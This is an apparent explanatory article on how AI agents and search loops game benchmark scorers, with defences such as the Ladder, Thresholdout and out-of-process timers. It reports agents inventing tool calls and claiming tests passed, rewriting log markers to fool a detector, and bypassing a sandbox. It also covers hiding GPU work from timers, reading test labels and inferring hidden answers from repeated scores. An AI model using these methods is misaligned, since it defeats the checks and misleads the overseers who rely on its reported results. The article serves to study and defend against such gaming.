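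A scorer that looks only at the damage will struggle here, because the server really is down and an attack through the intended vulnerability might also have brought it down. Designers of security tasks often hide a secret string, called a flag, where the agent should be able to reach it only by carrying out the intended attack, and ask the agent to submit it. A correct flag is better evidence, but it proves only that the agent has the flag. In at least 0.3% of the logs from Cybench, a benchmark of such tasks, the agent succeeded by searching the internet for flags and walkthroughs.

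In *CVE-Bench v2.0*, ddkang describes a similar gap in the scoring of the public CVE-Bench. One attack goal is to make a web application send a request to a forbidden outside server. The scorer used to check only whether anything had contacted that server, so it could not distinguish a request from the application from one sent by another program. The developers ran pilot experiments to look for such gaps, as a checklist for agent benchmarks recommends, and then tightened the criterion.

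### Why search finds rare mistakes

None of these cases requires an agent that wants to cheat. NIST's *Background*, which accompanies Hamin and Edelman's findings, deliberately leaves aside whether a model understood that its solution was unwelcome. A search loop can find such solutions by chance, and the arithmetic is simple. If each candidate has a probability p of triggering a mistake in the scorer, and the candidates are independent, the probability that at least one of n candidates triggers it is

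P = 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

Suppose one candidate in 1,000 triggers the mistake. A developer who tries the scorer on 20 ordinary submissions has a 2% chance of noticing it. A search that scores 1,000 candidates has about a 63% chance of hitting it (1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 0.63), and one that scores 3,000 has a 95% chance.

A scoring mistake does much more damage when a search loop selects submissions by score. One false pass among 1,000 submissions raises the average in an ordinary evaluation by a tenth of a percentage point. In a search loop, that false pass is likely to have the highest score, so the loop keeps it, builds on it and may return it as the final result.

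Zelikman and colleagues saw selection work this way when they did not strictly enforce limits on how many times an improver could call the language model or the scorer. Most generated programs respected the limits at first, but the ones that didn't performed better, so the loop came to select them.

The same researchers also generated 10,000 independent revisions of the improver and searched them for code that bypassed a sandbox. With GPT-4, 0.42% of revisions did so, and at that rate a batch of 1,000 has a 98.5% chance of containing at least one. Comments in the code justified the change on grounds of efficiency. A warning in the improver's code not to alter the sandbox setting made no statistically significant difference.

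For AlphaEvolve, n can be far larger than the number of programs the language model writes. In most of the experiments, the evolved programs were search methods. Each had a fixed time, for example 100 seconds, to find the best object it could, and might examine millions of objects. If the programs use the faulty scorer to guide this search, a mistake that affects one object in a million is no safer than one that affects one program in a thousand, because a million independent tries at a one-in-a-million event also have a 63% chance of at least one success.

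Real candidates are not independent, because each descends from earlier ones. If they all share an approach that never comes near the mistake, the formula overstates the danger. It understates the danger when each small step towards exploiting a mistake raises the score. In the triangle problem, every small shift of the points that cut off a little more of the curve improved the score, so the search could reach the exploit gradually instead of having to find it by chance.

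### Mistakes that better code can fix, and criteria that tests cannot complete

Most of the mistakes above have a definite fix. Whoever wrote the accuracy formula knew what accuracy meant, but the formula didn't compute it correctly for every possible input. Even the sorting tests are complete once they also check that the output contains the same numbers as the input.

A test that samples a much larger task is harder to correct. For a problem from the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad, AlphaEvolve had to write a program that covers an n × n grid with as few rectangular tiles as possible, leaving exactly one square uncovered in each row and column. The instructions called for a method that works for every n, but the scorer tested only perfect squares. The competition's own grid had n = 2,025, which is a perfect square, and the minimum for it is 2,112 tiles. AlphaEvolve found programs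 that were optimal for all perfect squares, but one of them performed erratically on other sizes. Georgiev and colleagues point out that the scorer had rewarded only performance on perfect squares.

Adding other grid sizes to the tests would help in that case. In other cases, no test a computer could run would settle the question. One problem is to find a set of N numbers with few distinct sums and few distinct products modulo a prime p. For N close to the square root of p, the best known constructions keep both counts to roughly N^(3/2) as N grows. At values of p around a billion, AlphaEvolve produced sets that did slightly better, which might have looked like a discovery.

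After studying the construction, Georgiev and colleagues concluded that the improvement was an artefact of small numbers and would disappear as N grew. The relevant error shrinks extremely slowly, in proportion to 1/log log N. When p is a billion, N is about 32,000. Halving the error from there would require an N with 47 digits, and no computer could store a set that large.

A proof covers every case at once, which the tests cannot do. The team also searched for small Kakeya sets, sets of points in a finite space that contain a line in every direction. The scorer tested each construction on many large primes. For one construction in three dimensions, the AI system Deep Think derived a formula for the size of the set and proved it, and another system, AlphaProof, translated the proof into Lean. In four dimensions the proof was too difficult for AlphaProof, so the mathematicians checked it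 by hand.

This works because mathematicians can state exactly what they want to prove. Nobody has a complete definition of a well-repaired web server or a useful research summary, so the operator has to choose some things to check and leave others out. The operator can add a test for each gap someone finds, but can't count the gaps that remain.

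## What if the agent produces the records from which it is scored?

A scorer can apply the right criterion correctly and still give a false score if its information comes from the agent. Suppose the developer now wants the sorting program to run faster. The program prints its own running time, and the scorer gives more points for a smaller number. The agent can get full marks by making the program print a tiny number, however long the sorting takes. Few developers would rely on a program to report its own running time, but many scorers use logs, measurements or timings that the agent's code produces or can influence. Everitt and colleagues would class most of these cases as input tampering, because the scoring program itself is unchanged.

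### The Darwin Gödel Machine

*Darwin Gödel Machine* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) describes a search loop in which a coding agent rewrites its own code. The loop starts with one agent, a program that lets a language model run commands and edit files. In each round, the loop picks an agent from an archive, favouring those with high scores. That agent reads the logs of its own evaluation, proposes a new feature and adds it to its code. The loop tests the resulting agent on coding tasks and archives it if it can still edit code. The language model never changes. Over 80 rounds, the best agent's success rate on a sample of SWE-bench Verified rose from 20% to 50%.

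The team noticed that when the model's input grew very long, the model sometimes wrote out a tool call and its result as ordinary text without calling any tool. In one log, it claimed that six tests had passed in a thousandth of a second and explained why such a short time was expected, although no test had run. Sakana AI's *The Darwin Gödel Machine*, an account by the company where several of the researchers work, adds that these logs became part of the model's later input, and the agent then treated its changes as tested.

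Zhang and colleagues ran the loop again for 150 rounds, this time rewarding agents for not inventing tool use. Each new agent attempted three tasks. On each task, it could earn up to one point for a log without invented tool use. If the log was clean, it could earn up to one more for using tools in every call to the model. The final score was the average across tasks, so the maximum was 2.0.

To detect invented tool calls, the team had the agent's code write special markers into the log whenever it actually used a tool. The detector then searched the model's own text for these markers, since finding one there meant the model was imitating a tool call. Agents gamed the score more often when they could see the detector's code, so the team hid it while the agents rewrote themselves. The team also instructed the agents not to change the markers.

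Agent 114 scored a perfect 2.0 after only two modifications in its line of descent, but it had not solved the problem. In the second modification, its parent had replaced the lines that wrote the markers with lines that recorded tool use in another format. The detector still searched for the old markers, so it reported no invented tool calls. Agent 96 scored 1.67 and had made real progress. Agents in its line of descent had tried several remedies, such as deleting a claimed tool call from the model's text when no tool had run. But the loop is more likely to select high scorers as parents, so other things being equal it would build on agent 114 more often than on agent 96.

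Hiding the detector did not help because the detector depended on markers that the agent's own code wrote. A comment in the new code describes the change as a switch to a structured format, which is an ordinary thing for a programmer to do. The change broke an explicit instruction, but we can't tell from the code whether the model meant to defeat the detector, and the change raised the score either way. Freezing all the logging code would also have had a drawback, since the changes that led to agent 96 began with better logging.

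Sakana AI says the team caught the false score because the archive keeps a traceable record of every code change. The agents had tampered with the log, but they could not tamper with this record because they cannot modify the code the loop uses to maintain the archive. Someone still had to read the changes, which is practical for 150 agents but would be much harder for a loop that produces millions of programs.

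### Work that the timer does not see

Running time seems harder to falsify, since the scorer can run the timer itself. Developers now use language models to write programs for graphics processors (GPUs), the chips that do most of the calculation in AI, and score these programs by speed. Engineers call these programs kernels, but they are unrelated to Lean's kernel. On KernelBench, a widely used benchmark, a submission must give the same results as a reference program, and its score depends on how much faster it runs than the reference.

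The computer's main processor puts GPU jobs into a queue, called a stream, and carries on without waiting for them to finish. KernelBench's timer placed marks in the main stream before and after running the submission. But a GPU can work through several streams at once. If the submission puts its calculation into a new stream, the main stream contains almost nothing between the two marks, so the GPU reaches the end mark almost immediately. The results are still correct when the scorer checks them, because it first waits for the GPU to finish everything.

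Li, Wang and colleagues (2025) ran into this problem in *CUDA-L1* while training a language model to write faster GPU programs, with measured speed as the reward. Of 250 programs, 82 ran work in extra streams that the timer did not measure, and the overall speed-up appeared to be 18-fold. With this and other loopholes closed, the finished system's average speed-up was 3.12-fold and its median 1.42-fold. The researchers found that changing the model's instructions was not enough, so they changed the timer to make the main stream wait for the submission's other streams before it reaches the end mark. This works only if the scorer tracks every stream.

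A submission can also do the work after the timer stops. Users of KernelBench found programs that returned an object resembling the answer but calculated the answer's values only when the scorer compared the object with the reference. Li and colleagues responded by requiring programs to return an ordinary array of numbers already in memory.

Other submissions do the work before the timer starts. *SOL-ExecBench* (Lin, Modi and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark paper from NVIDIA, describes programs that calculated the answer during the correctness check, stored it, and returned the stored copy during the timed runs. Another program used a feature that records a sequence of GPU operations once and then replays it. The calculation ran in a stream that the recording didn't cover, so the first pass produced the right answer and the timed replays did nothing. A human programmer could do the same by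 accident. In all, the benchmark's checks flagged 14.5% of the agents' submissions for gaming.

GPU MODE (2026), a community that hosts GPU programming contests, analysed a false speed-up that occurred even though the timer measured all the work. The timer ran a submission on 15 problems in a row and divided the total time by 15. An agent's program collected all 15 problems, solved them together in one call, and did nothing in the other 14 calls. Starting a job took about 19.5 microseconds whatever its size, and the combined job incurred this delay only once. In the test case where the program gained most, one problem took 18.75 microseconds on its own and all 15 together took 72.51, so the timer reported 4.83 microseconds per problem, a 3.88-fold speed-up.

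The total was accurate, but dividing it by 15 gave a valid time per problem only if each call solved one problem. A user with only one problem to solve would have seen no improvement. To fix this, GPU MODE times each call separately and waits for the GPU to finish each time, which adds about 75 microseconds to each round of 15.

Most of the known exploits on KernelBench target the scoring process. *Hardening Agent Benchmarks with Adversarial Hacker-Fixer Loops* (2026) collected 15 publicly reported exploits and classified 11 of them as attacks on the timing or correctness checks. Stanford Scaling Intelligence Lab's *KernelBench v0.1* also lists programs that do nothing and pass because the reference program's answer is still in memory.

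False speed-ups also occur outside GPU programming. Shetty and Jain (2025) ran a detector on agents' attempts at GSO, a benchmark for making existing software faster. On average, the detector flagged 30% of a model's solutions as gaming, and 18% of attempts both gamed the task and passed the correctness tests. Some stored the results of earlier calls, while others deleted features.

### Who computes the accuracy?

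In many machine-learning tasks, the agent trains a model and the score is the model's accuracy on test data. In the simplest arrangement, the agent's own script calculates the accuracy and writes it to a file, and the scorer copies the number from there. The file is not evidence that the number came from the model, or that a model exists. The empty model file in Thaman's benchmark passed for this reason.

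Alternatively, the scorer can run the trained model on the test data and calculate the accuracy itself. Atinafu and Cohen compared this accuracy with the one the evaluation script reported. Their agents trained models to judge credit risk, classify photographs or recognise the sentiment of a sentence. When agents could edit the script, it often reported an accuracy well above what clean code calculated from the same model.

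A difference between the two numbers does not prove that the agent cheated. Atinafu and Cohen also ran a control agent that changed nothing, and the numbers still differed in 11 of 240 runs. They treat a mismatch as inconclusive unless there is other evidence, such as an altered evaluation script.

Recalculating the accuracy also doesn't show how the model achieved it. Atinafu and Cohen wrote a scripted attack that read the test data or its labels during training. It succeeded in all 240 runs in which clean code calculated the score but the test files remained readable. The calculation was correct, but a model that has seen the answers can do well without learning the task. Blocking access to the test files during training stopped the attack.

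Agents left to work normally never tried to read the test data, but they ran on small language models, and more capable models may behave differently. Scoring these agents with clean code increased the median running time by 25% to 31%.

### Moving the record to the scorer's side

The general remedy is to have the scorer's side create the record. In the Darwin Gödel Machine, a program outside the agent could have run the tools and kept its own log. The detector would then have compared the model's claims with that log, and deleting markers from the agent's code would not have changed the result.

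This is harder when the agent is supposed to improve its own tools. Some of the loop's useful changes were to the agent's file editor, and those changes would have been impossible if the operator had locked every tool in advance. The operator could let agents build their own tools and log only the basic commands those tools issue, but the detector would then have to match those commands to claims such as "I edited the file".

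For GPU programs, *RealisticTritonBench* (2026) moves the timer into a separate process. It installs the submission in a working language-model system, then measures how long the system takes to start replying and to produce each further piece of text. If the submission hides work in another GPU stream, either the work delays the reply and the timer records the delay, or the work is unfinished when the system needs the result, and the system produces wrong text that fails the accuracy check.

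The drawback is that the timer also measures everything else the system does. If a GPU program accounts for 5% of the reply time, making it twice as fast shortens the reply by only 2.5%, which normal variation could hide.

An operator who wants to time the program alone has to keep the timer close to it and protect it from tampering. In *CANN Bench* (2026), a benchmark for Huawei's Ascend AI chips, Lin and colleagues guard the timing software before and during each run and reject the result if they can no longer trust the measurement. They check that the timing functions are still at their original places in memory, and they move the input data before every repetition so that a program cannot use the data's location to look up a stored answer. They also ban extra streams, which excludes some legitimate programs, but they argue that large language model calculations rarely benefit from them.

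They also compare each measured time with a physical limit. A program can't finish before the GPU has done the necessary arithmetic and moved the necessary data, so the shortest possible time is roughly

T = max(operations ÷ peak calculation speed, bytes moved ÷ memory bandwidth)

For one problem this comes to 0.06 milliseconds. A measured time below the limit triggers a review of both the submission and the limit. The limit could be wrong because it is estimated only from the size of the data, and a program may find a legitimate shortcut in the values. The check misses many false speed-ups. Lin and colleagues found that a program can be ten times faster than the reference and still take more than ten times the minimum. Such a program could falsely report another tenfold speed-up without crossing the limit.

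Some facts are visible only from inside the agent's process. For example, a GPU program may calculate with 16-bit numbers, which is faster but less precise, and then convert the results to the required 32-bit format, so the output format doesn't show that lower precision was used. Lin and colleagues therefore check whether the results are close enough to the reference, and accept lower precision if they are. Similarly, they guard against stored answers by running several correctness trials with new random inputs.

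It is harder to tell what a program read. Atinafu and Cohen log which files the training code opens, but their logging runs in the same process as that code, so a more capable agent might be able to switch it off. The operating system could keep the log instead, but the log would still show only which files the code opened, not what it did with their contents.

The same limit applies to tool use. An outside log can prove that an agent ran its tests and that two failed, but it cannot show whether the agent took the failures into account when it decided that the work was finished. The agent can explain its decision, but the explanation is another record that the agent wrote.

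## How much of a hidden test can an agent learn from its scores?

An agent can game a scorer even if the scorer keeps its own records, runs nothing the agent wrote and calculates every score correctly. Because each score depends on the hidden tests, the agent can learn something about the tests from its scores. If it is allowed to submit many times, it can choose each submission for what the score will reveal, regardless of the submission's quality.

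### Recovering 1,000 answers

Suppose a hidden test has 1,000 yes-or-no questions, and its author picked the right answers, or labels, by tossing a coin. The agent submits 1,000 answers, and the scorer returns the exact number that are correct. Because the labels are random, studying the questions can't help, so any accuracy above 50% comes from the scores or from luck.

The agent starts by answering "no" to everything and gets 492 right. It then changes the first answer to "yes". If the count rises to 493, the first label is "yes", and if it falls to 491, the label is "no". The agent repeats this for the next 998 questions, so after 1,000 submissions it knows 999 labels. It can work out the last one from the original count, and its next submission scores 100%.

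Changing two answers at a time takes fewer submissions. The count rises by two if both labels are "yes" and falls by two if both are "no", so half the time the agent learns both labels from one submission. Otherwise it needs one more submission to tell which label is "yes". That averages one and a half submissions per pair, or about 750 in all.

Cleverer designs can do better still, but there is a limit. A score can take 1,001 values, from 0 to 1,000, so it carries at most log₂(1001) ≈ 9.97 bits. One bit is the information in the answer to a yes-or-no question whose two answers are equally likely. The labels hold 1,000 bits and a hundred scores carry at most 997, so no method can guarantee recovering every label with fewer than 101 submissions. Even 101 is optimistic, because scores on random labels cluster around 500, and a predictable score reveals less. The score of a submission chosen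 in advance carries only about 6 bits, so an agent that planned all its submissions beforehand would need at least 166.

The same calculation gives a minimum for other kinds of feedback:

| What the scorer returns | Most bits per submission | Fewest submissions that could reveal all 1,000 labels |
|---|---|---|
| A result for each question | 1,000 | 1 |
| The exact number correct | 9.97 | 101 |
| Accuracy to the nearest whole per cent | 6.66 | 151 |
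| One pass or fail for the whole test | 1 | 1,000 |

How close an agent can get to the last figure depends on the pass mark. If only a perfect list passes, each failure rules out just one of 2¹⁰⁰⁰ possible sets of labels, and the agent will never finish. With a lower pass mark, the agent can learn much more by starting from a submission that only just passes and changing one answer at a time. If the change makes it fail, the old answer was right, and if it still passes, the old answer was wrong, so each submission reveals a label. On a real task, an agent could find such a starting point by taking a good solution and making it slightly worse until it only just passes.

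If an agent sees a result for each question and the answers are yes or no, it can work out every label from one submission. In the sorting example, the agent would learn which of the 100 hidden lists its program gets wrong, but not what those lists contain. Developers often want this kind of feedback because an honest agent can use it to find a bug.

### Sixty per cent accuracy with no skill

An agent can also raise its score without knowing any single label for certain. *The Ladder* (Blum and Hardt, 2015) describes a way to do this in contests like those on Kaggle, where people compete to make the best predictions on a data set. The contestant submits k lists of random answers, keeps the lists that get at least half the answers right, and then answers each question by majority vote among them.

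Discarding the other lists wastes information. A list that is 49% right becomes 51% right when every answer is reversed, so the contestant can do better by reversing every list that scores below 50% and taking a majority vote across all k.

The number of correct answers in a random list has a mean of n/2 and a standard deviation of √n/2. On average it misses n/2, in one direction or the other, by √(n/2π). After the reversals every miss is in the right direction, so a list's vote on any given question is correct with probability

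p = 1/2 + 1/√(2πn)

For n = 4,000 this is 50.6%, or about 25 extra correct answers per list. Now take one question and count the correct votes minus the wrong ones. The mean of this difference is k(2p − 1) = k√(2/πn), and its standard deviation is close to √k. The majority is right when the difference is positive, so the expected accuracy is about

Φ(√(2k/πn))

where Φ(x) is the probability that a normally distributed quantity falls less than x standard deviations above its mean. With n = 4,000 and k = 400, this is Φ(0.25), or about 60%. If the contestant had simply submitted the best of the 400 random lists, it would have scored about 52%.

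The vote uses only whether each list scored above or below half. With 4,000 exact scores, a contestant could instead recover all 4,000 labels one at a time, but Blum and Hardt prove that the vote still works when the scores are off by as much as 1/√n, which is 1.6 percentage points here. The contestant also doesn't need to know which questions count. In their experiment, only 4,000 of 12,000 labels determined the public score. The vote raised that score well above 50%, while the same list stayed at about 50% on the other 8,000.

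A search loop can do something similar by accident. If it generates many versions of a program, keeps the ones that score slightly better and merges their features, some of those features will have raised the score only by luck on these particular tests.

### A perfect score in a cancer-screening contest

Whitehill (2017), in *Climbing the Kaggle Leaderboard by Exploiting the Log-Loss Oracle*, recovered labels in a real contest. Contestants had to sort images of the cervix into three categories. For each image, they submitted a probability for each category, and Kaggle scored them by log-loss. The penalty for an image is minus the logarithm of the probability the contestant gave to the correct category. The score is the average penalty, so lower is better.

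A contestant can learn more from this score than from a count of correct answers, because they can choose the probabilities so that every combination of labels gives a different total. Whitehill's example has two images. The probabilities for the first give a penalty of 2, 1 or 0.7, depending on its true category, and those for the second give a penalty of 8, 4 or 0.02. If the reported average is 3, the total is 6, which only 2 + 4 can produce, so the contestant learns both labels from one score.

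The contest's first stage had 512 test images and allowed five submissions a day. Whitehill probed up to six images at a time, which gives 729 possible combinations of the three labels. He set the probabilities for all images not yet identified to one third so that he knew their contribution to the score. After 98 rounds he had found all 512 labels, which gave him a log-loss of 0.00000 and fourth place out of 848 without training a model or downloading the images.

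Those 512 images made up a quarter of the larger test set used for the final ranking. Whitehill had still guessed one third for all the others, and his entry fell to 225th.

### Agents that probe their scorers

Whitehill set out to show that this was possible, but in 2026 AI agents did it without being asked. In *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, Wen, Qiu and colleagues gave nine agents based on Claude Opus 4.6 the research problem of training a strong language model using only a weaker model's labels. The score was 0 if the strong model did no better than its weak teacher and 1 if it did as well as a model trained on the correct labels. The researchers removed all the correct labels from the agents' environments. An agent sent its predictions for the test examples to a remote service, which returned a score.

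Some agents recovered labels through that service by submitting each of the two possible answers for a test example, with every other prediction unchanged, and keeping the one that scored higher. They did this for the five examples they were least sure of. This was efficient because checking an answer that is equally likely to be right or wrong yields a full bit of information, compared with an average of 0.29 bits for an answer that is 95% likely to be right.

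Agents also tried many random seeds (the starting numbers that determine the random choices in training), picked the model that scored best, and used it to train the next generation. This has a similar effect to stealing labels, because the final score partly reflects which seeds were lucky on this test. Wen and colleagues say that none of them had predicted the gaming they found. According to Anthropic's summary of the study, *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026), the researchers detected and disqualified entries that gamed the tasks.

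An agent can learn more by submitting a program than by submitting a list of answers, because the program runs on the hidden inputs. The sorting agent, for example, can count the hidden lists that contain repeated numbers, rather than only infer from a changed score that some exist. It submits a program that sorts those lists correctly and returns an empty list for all the others. If the scorer checks properly, the score reveals exactly how many there are. The same method works for any other feature the program can detect.

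METR found a more aggressive use of intermediate submissions, those made before an agent's final attempt, when it evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026. Some of the model's submissions contained exploits that revealed information about a task's hidden tests. In another task, the model extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer. METR detected gaming more often in GPT-5.6 Sol than in any other public model it had evaluated with the same agent software.

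Gaming made the main result almost meaningless, because the estimate depends so heavily on how gamed attempts are counted. METR's time horizon is the length of task a model can complete half the time, measured by how long a skilled person would need. METR's standard method counts gamed attempts as failures, which gives GPT-5.6 Sol a horizon of 11.3 hours (95% confidence interval 5 to 40). Excluding those attempts gives 71 hours (13 to 11,400), and counting them as successes gives more than 270 hours. METR does not consider any of these figures robust.

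The range is so wide partly because METR has few long tasks. The Decoder's *OpenAI's new flagship model GPT-5.6 Sol cheats on software tests* reports that only five of the 228 tasks are meant to take 16 hours or more, so how a few attempts are scored can change the estimate a lot. Counting gamed attempts as failures isn't clearly right either, since the model might have solved some of those tasks if it hadn't gamed them.

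### Fewer scores and coarser scores

One defence is to limit the number of submissions. In the majority vote, the gain over 50% grows roughly with the square root of the number of submissions, so an operator has to cut submissions by a factor of four to halve the gain. On 4,000 labels, 400 submissions give 60%, 100 give 55% and 10 give 51.6%. Making the test four times larger also roughly halves the gain. With 400,000 labels, 400 submissions would give only 51%.

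Submission limits are less effective against a method that extracts several labels from each score. Whitehill's 98 rounds fit into 20 days at five submissions a day. Wen and colleagues allowed unlimited submissions in their study, but they report that a cap suppressed the gaming only when it was extremely tight, at about 10 submissions over hundreds of hours of research. Under any practical cap, the agents used their submissions more carefully and still gamed the score. A cap of about 10 also removes most of the feedback that an honest agent would use to improve.

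Rounding the scores limits how much each one reveals. Whitehill tested this in a simulation where the scorer used a fixed 512 of 2,048 examples and the attacker didn't know which. With scores rounded to five decimal places, the attacker inferred 93.6% of the labels correctly. Accuracy fell to 78.7% with four decimals, 59.4% with three, 47.8% with two and 38.8% with one, compared with 33.3% from guessing.

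Rounding is weaker against an agent that changes one answer at a time. Suppose the scorer rounds accuracy on the 1,000 questions to the nearest per cent. Most single changes leave the rounded score the same, but the agent can keep changing answers until one more correct answer would raise it from 70% to 71%. From then on, every change to a single answer again reveals a label, as with the pass mark. To prevent this, the operator must make the point at which the rounded score changes unpredictable, for instance by adding random noise before rounding.

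Coarse scores also hide legitimate progress. An operator would need to round scores to steps larger than 1.6 points to stop the majority vote on 4,000 labels. A search loop that improves a program by half a point at a time would then get no sign that its changes were helping.

### The Ladder

Blum and Hardt propose an algorithm, the Ladder, that selectively withholds information about scores. It keeps track of the contestant's best score so far. If a new submission beats that score by more than a set step, the Ladder reports the new score, rounded to a multiple of the step. Otherwise it repeats the old best. A contestant therefore gets the same reply whether a submission is slightly better than the previous best, slightly worse or far worse.

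This deprives the majority vote of most of the replies it needs. The first few random lists may set new records, but each record makes the next one harder to reach, so the number of useful replies grows only with the logarithm of k. In Blum and Hardt's experiment, even a version of the vote adapted to the Ladder gained no more than one would expect from the best of k random lists.

They also prove a guarantee that holds for any strategy. If scores run from 0 to 1, then with high probability the reported best score is within about

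(log(kn)/n)^(1/3)

of the true best, up to a constant factor. With ordinary scores the error can grow like √(k/n), so the Ladder's advantage becomes enormous as k grows. They prove as well that no scorer can guarantee an error below about √(log k/n), even if the contestant fixes every submission in advance.

The Ladder's guarantee is weak on tests of ordinary size. For 4,000 labels and 400 submissions, and ignoring the constant, the formula gives an error of 15 percentage points, which is more than the majority vote gains from ordinary scores. *Toward a Better Understanding of Leaderboard* (2015) calculates that reducing the error to one point takes a million test examples, and asks whether the organiser should give contestants that data for training instead. It adds that no known efficient attack does as much damage as the formula allows, so the Ladder may work better than its guarantee.

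Researchers have found ways to beat the Ladder, though. *Reducing overfitting in challenge-based competitions* (2016) reports a weakness that severely inflates scores when the test is small. *Climbing a shaky ladder* (2017) describes a modified majority-vote attack that is very effective against the standard Ladder. Adding random noise with a standard deviation of 3/√n, where n is the number of test labels, mostly neutralises this attack. With 4,000 labels, however, that standard deviation is 4.7 percentage points.

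The Ladder also fails if a contestant can open a new account for every submission, since a new account has no previous best to beat. Kaggle's rules forbid this, but people who run AI agents often launch many copies in parallel. The nine agents in the weak-to-strong study shared their findings and code in a forum. An operator whose parallel agents share results like this should run one Ladder for the whole group.

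The Ladder would affect honest contestants very little, at least in the contest that Blum and Hardt examined. They replayed 1,785 real submissions to a Kaggle contest on photo quality, using a version of the Ladder that sets its own step size, and got almost the same rankings as Kaggle had. The Ladder could hinder a search loop more, because such a loop often builds on small gains, which the Ladder hides.

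### The reusable holdout

Dwork, Feldman and colleagues (2015), in *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse*, start from the fact that an agent usually has some training data of its own. It can measure a model's accuracy on that data, so it needs the hidden data, which statisticians call a holdout set, only to check whether that accuracy carries over to new data.

Their algorithm, Thresholdout, therefore measures the model on both sets. If the two accuracies are close, say within one percentage point, it returns the training accuracy. The agent already knew that number, so it learns only that the two are close. If they differ by more, Thresholdout returns the accuracy on the hidden data plus random noise, and deducts one from a fixed budget. When the budget runs out, it stops answering. It also adds noise to the threshold, so that an agent can't find the exact point where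 the answer changes, as it could with rounded scores.

The number of questions that Thresholdout can answer accurately grows exponentially with n, the size of the hidden set, provided that fewer than roughly n² of them exceed the threshold. The questions that count towards this limit come mainly from models that merely memorise the training data. *The Generic Holdout* (2018), which proposes an alternative, names the quadratic limit as a drawback.

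These results describe growth rates, and the actual numbers are much less encouraging. Suppose an operator wants 95% confidence that 1,000 answers are all accurate to within 10 percentage points, with a budget of 10. With the constants in Dwork and colleagues' theorem, the hidden set would need about 17 million examples. Testing each submission on 530 fresh examples and then discarding them would give the same assurance with only 530,000 in total. Thresholdout may do far better in practice than its worst case, and it eventually needs fewer examples than fresh testing as the number of questions grows, but the theorem guarantees nothing for a test with a few thousand examples.

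Thresholdout also has to run the agent's model on data the agent hasn't seen, so the agent must submit the model itself rather than a list of answers. This requirement is useful even without the noise and the budget. *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, by Chen, Wen and Kirchner, uses it in a follow-up to the weak-to-strong study. The agents submitted trained models and never saw the test examples, so they couldn't change the answer to one chosen example and see whether the score changed.

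Agents still tried to game the follow-up in other ways. Anthropic reports that a monitoring model found attempts in 39 of about 1,600 transcripts (2.4%). An operator who accepts trained models also faces the risks of loading whatever the agent sends.

### Why Kaggle contestants rarely overfit

Public leaderboards have held up well in practice, even though scores can reveal a lot about a hidden test. *A Meta-Analysis of Overfitting in Machine Learning* (Roelofs, Shankar and colleagues, 2019) examined more than a hundred Kaggle contests. In each, contestants could see their scores on one hidden set throughout, while a second set, used only once, determined the final ranking. If contestants had been fitting their models to the first set, their scores should have dropped on the second. The study found little evidence of such overfitting.

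Later evidence is mostly consistent with this. *Kaggle Chronicles* (2025) finds that the two scores generally move together during a contest, though both vary a good deal and a few contests show large gaps. *Machine Learning scientific competitions and datasets* (2020) describes an exception in a particle-physics contest with nearly 2,000 participants. One team, which said it had adjusted its parameters semi-automatically to raise its public score, led the public leaderboard but finished eighth.

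Blum and Hardt suggest a reason for the general pattern. If contestants use the leaderboard only to check whether a new model is clearly better than the last, small score differences don't affect what they do next, so they are in effect running the Ladder algorithm by hand. Contestants also know that the final ranking uses other data, so they gain nothing by fitting a model to the public set.

Neither reason applies reliably to automated search. A search loop usually acts on small score differences, and it may submit far more often than a person would. If the operator uses the same score to guide the search and to judge the result, fitting the test improves the judged result. Roelofs and colleagues studied human analysts who were mostly trying to build good models, so their finding is weak evidence about an agent that changes one answer at a time to infer the labels from the score.

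Choosing the highest-scoring method can inflate its score even when no agent tries to game the test. Chen and colleagues note that their best method was the top of roughly 150 scored attempts, so its score is biased upwards. If all 150 were equally good and each score had a random error of one point, the best would appear about 2.6 points better than it was. The bias is smaller when the methods differ in quality.

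The two Anthropic studies suggest that automated search can also find real improvements under these conditions. In the weak-to-strong study, the agents reached 0.97 on the chat data they had been scored on, compared with the 0.23 that two researchers had reached in a week. The best method then scored 0.94 on mathematics and 0.47 on coding, two data sets that the agents had not used to develop it. The second-best scored 0.75 on mathematics but made the coding results worse. One of the top methods was also tried on a much larger model in Anthropic's own training system, but the improvement was too small to distinguish from noise.

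In the follow-up, the agents tried to correct ten kinds of misbehaviour in language models, such as deception and flattery. For each kind, they worked against three to five benchmarks, and a method had to improve results on all of them to score well. For all ten kinds, the top-scoring method also beat the untrained model on a benchmark that the agents never saw. When Chen and colleagues gave the agents only one benchmark, the improvement did not carry over.

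## What can pass through shared files, caches and networks?

An agent needs many submissions to work out a hidden test from its scores. It can skip that work if the answers are stored somewhere it can read, or if another agent has left notes about them. In both cases, the agent gets the information through a side channel, a path outside the intended handover between agent and scorer.

An agent's own environment may still contain material left over from when the environment was built. Agents in separate environments may share a store, such as a cache of software packages or the archive of a search loop. An agent with network access can also find answers that other people have published online. These side channels don't run through the scoring code, so isolating that code leaves them open.

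### Fixes left in the version history

SWE-bench and similar benchmarks take their tasks from real bugs in public software projects. These projects are usually kept in Git, which stores each saved version of the code as a commit. To set a task, the benchmark's builders copy the whole project and restore its files to the commit just before the bug was fixed. The later commits often stay in the copy, under other branches or under tags (names that mark particular commits). An agent that searches all the commits for words from the bug report can find the fix and apply it. The scorer then runs its unaltered tests, which pass because the fix is real.

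NIST notes that users of SWE-bench Verified had caught agents doing this. *Through the looking glass of benchmark hacking* (Adams, Patankar and Martin, 2026) describes how Poolside, a company that trains coding models, found the same leak on SWE-bench Pro. Over one weekend, the score of a model in training rose by 20% to about 64%, which would have put it at the top of the leaderboard, ahead of much larger models. Its scores on other benchmarks had not jumped, so the team suspected gaming and soon found the later commits in the task environments.

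The team removed everything outside the current branch. This is easy to do, but it is also easy to miss something. The builders of SWE-bench Multilingual had deleted the other branches but left tags that could lead to the fix. SWE-PolyBench's published environments did not contain the leak, but anyone who rebuilt them with the benchmark's build code could bring it back.

Cursor, which makes an AI code editor, uses a stricter method. According to Jain's *Reward hacking is swamping model intelligence gains*, the company deletes the whole commit history before the agent starts, puts the project into a new history with a single commit, and restores the original only for scoring. This removes all later commits, but it also removes the earlier ones, so the agent can't read them to learn why a piece of code exists, as programmers often do. Poolside's method is more realistic because it keeps the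 earlier commits, but someone has to check that no later ones remain.

### Other leftovers in the environment

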